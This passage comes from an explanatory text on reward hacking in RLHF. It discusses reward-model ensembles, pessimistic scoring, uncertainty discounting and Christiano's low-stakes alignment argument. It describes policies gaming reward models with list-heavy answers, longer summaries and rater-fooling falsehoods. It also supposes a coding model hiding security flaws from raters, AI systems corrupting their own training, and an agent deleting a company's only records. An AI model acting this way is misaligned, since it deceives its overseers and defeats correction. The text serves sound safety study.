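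Eisenstein and colleagues then combined five reward models at a time. In best-of-N selection on the Reddit summaries, the chosen response beat the base policy's in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that did not. In reinforcement learning, ensembles with different pretraining also showed the fewest cases of over-optimisation. These win rates come from a larger reward model, which was fitted to the same comparisons and may share some of the ensemble's errors. A separate language-model judge found more reward hacking.

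Pretraining five models takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less. Several scoring layers can share one network, each ensemble member can have its own small set of extra parameters, or the developer can average the parameters of several reward models into one. These designs usually save compute by sharing the pretrained network, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining make more similar mistakes.

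Even the more varied ensembles missed some errors. When policies were trained for helpful dialogue, about half of their answers were lists if the reward came from any one of three of the five reward models, or from the whole ensemble. Only about 8% of answers in the original comparisons were lists, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so raters had shown no general preference for them. The shift toward lists therefore looks like an extrapolation error that several reward models shared.

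Policies trained to summarise Reddit posts wrote summaries about twice as long as before. The summaries that raters preferred had been slightly longer than the ones they rejected, so their mild preference for length may have contributed. Having the original raters judge the final summaries would help settle whether it did.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble estimates uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but underestimates it far from that data. Similar networks can extend the same pattern in the same wrong direction.

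### What disagreement reveals

Suppose three reward models score three of the earlier answers, with these invented results:

| Answer | V | L | Three scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 1 | 1 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| C: wrong, but fools raters | 0 | 1 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| D: odd string | 0 | 0 | 3.0, 0.0, −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.37 |

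The labels don't cover D, so each reward model extrapolates differently, and their disagreement reveals the extrapolation error. They agree about C because all three learned the same mistaken judgment from the same raters. Adding more reward models wouldn't reveal that mistake and would only make the agreement look more convincing.

If all three ensemble members give the plainly wrong answer B a score of 0, training on the lowest score at a beta of 0.25 gives 72% correct answers, 24% convincing falsehoods and almost no odd strings. These shares are nearly the same as when the developer corrected only D. An ensemble can therefore compensate for missing labels when its members' errors differ, but it can't replace a better standard.

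The mean also keeps D below A in this example. It would fail if the first reward model scored D at 9, because it would then be 2.5, while the lowest score would still be −1.5. Such extreme cases seem to have been uncommon in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, since the mean usually did about as well as any other rule. The lowest score did worse overall.

Combining scores from several reward models also requires a common zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not set. If one model scored every response 10 points lower than the others, the lowest score would always come from that model. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty during training that keeps the two scores in each comparison centred near zero.

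### Discounting uncertain rewards

Besides taking the lowest score, pessimistic scoring can subtract more from the reward as uncertainty increases. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* measures uncertainty by combining disagreement among several estimates of an action's long-term value with disagreement among annotators about its reward. When either kind of disagreement is high, the action counts for less in training.

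The paper reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in small grid worlds, and safety violations that stayed near zero with up to 30% noise in the annotations. But the annotators were simulated, so these results don't show how well disagreement among human annotators would identify bad rewards.

The method depends on an explicit assumption that the expected gap between proxy and true reward is no larger than some function that rises with the two kinds of uncertainty. This assumption can fail, as with the convincing falsehood C, when the raters and reward models all agree on a wrong reward.

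Repeated experience could cause a different failure. The first kind of uncertainty concerns value estimates, which may converge as the agent repeats an exploit. If the annotators also agree with each other, the discount would shrink even though the reward was still wrong.

Pessimism also penalises good responses for being unusual. Suppose the policy writes an answer twice as good as A, and the three reward models score it 3.5, 2.0 and 0.5. The mean of 2.0 is right, but the lowest score is 0.5 and the mean minus the standard deviation is 0.78. Both cautious rules therefore rank this answer below A, and training would steer the policy away from a real improvement.

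Bukharin and colleagues found a correlation of −0.05 between disagreement and gold reward among ordinary responses, so disagreement was almost no help in identifying the worse ones. Among responses from the attacking policy, the correlation was −0.70. The second figure may overstate how well disagreement tracks quality, because the policy had searched for responses that one reward model scored low. Even so, it seems sensible to penalise only unusually large disagreement, since penalising every small difference would mostly add noise.

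The developer can also send the disputed responses to raters. If they approve of an unusual response, the developer keeps the improvement, and if they reject it, the reward model gains a useful label. Christiano and colleagues used disagreement this way in 2017, showing people the clips on which the reward models' predictions varied most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random, so disagreement is only a rough guide to which labels will help. It also can't reveal an error that every reward model shares, which is a reason to have raters label some randomly chosen responses too.

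### When no single decision matters much

Fresh labels always arrive after the policy has changed. In a post on *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano explains when this delay is acceptable. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

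When each mistake does little harm, developers do not have to anticipate every unfamiliar case. The system may do badly for a while when the cases change, but developers can train it on the new cases until it adapts, and the total harm in the meantime is small. Distribution shift is then no longer a separate problem, and the main difficulty is finding a good objective to train on.

Christiano gives a mathematical version. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, k the number of decisions that pass before new data affects the system, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within a constant multiple of

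ρ × k × √T.

If ρ is 1, k is 100 and T is one million, this comes to 100,000 (ignoring the constant), or 0.1 per decision. If T is 100 million, it rises to one million, or 0.01 per decision. The average loss falls because the total grows more slowly than the number of decisions.

To justify the bound, Christiano measures the loss from each decision as the value lost by not making the aligned choice, assuming the system behaves well afterward. These losses add up exactly to the total loss. Standard results bound such a sum for gradient descent, the usual training method, when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped) and the system being matched stays fixed. Neural networks' loss functions aren't convex, but he expects a similar bound to hold as long as training can find the aligned system about as easily as an unaligned one.

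The experiments by Wolf and colleagues partly support this argument. Over-optimisation declined as they relabelled and retrained, but some policies never recovered from early mistakes when training continued from where it had left off. A developer may therefore sometimes have to restart from an earlier policy.

The argument also assumes a perfect objective. For an evaluator that learns from raters, this means L equals V for every outcome that comes up, so the argument does not cover specification error.

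### Irreversible errors

The low-stakes condition fails if one decision can do lasting harm before anyone retrains the system. If an agent deletes the only copy of a company's records, the result may be a very clear label, but retraining on it will not restore the records. In the formula, ρ becomes very large. If one decision can cause a loss of 10 million units, the earlier calculation for 100 million decisions gives 100,000 units per decision, which is too large to be reassuring.

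The condition also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take resources from people. Otherwise, the first exploit could prevent the correction meant to follow it.

Protection must then come before the action. Adversarial training may find the error in time, and pessimistic scoring makes more sense because missing a good opportunity does much less harm than a disaster, but neither can guarantee safety. If a wrong action does 1,000 times as much harm as a right one does good, the action is worth taking only if the chance of error is below about one in 1,000. Agreement among five reward models cannot establish that the chance is that low, especially if they share their training data.

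Developers can sometimes lower the stakes directly by keeping backups, letting an agent work on a copy of the records, or requiring a person to approve any deletion. A mistake then does little harm, and fresh labels can correct it in the usual way.

### Outcomes that raters cannot judge

Low stakes don't help if raters can't tell that something has gone wrong. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do great harm there if people did not understand the steps, because the situation could gradually get worse without anyone objecting.

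Suppose a coding model starts writing programs that are too long for raters to check. The raters run each program, see that it works, and approve it without noticing a security flaw. Each new round of labels then makes the evaluator more confident that such programs are good. The remedy has to let raters see these flaws, for instance through assisted evaluation.

Sometimes an outcome is hard to judge only because the evidence comes late. Christiano notes that the best decision may depend on facts nobody learns until years later. For example, a developer could refit a reward model for medical advice every week on raters' opinions, but might wait years to find out which advice kept patients healthy.
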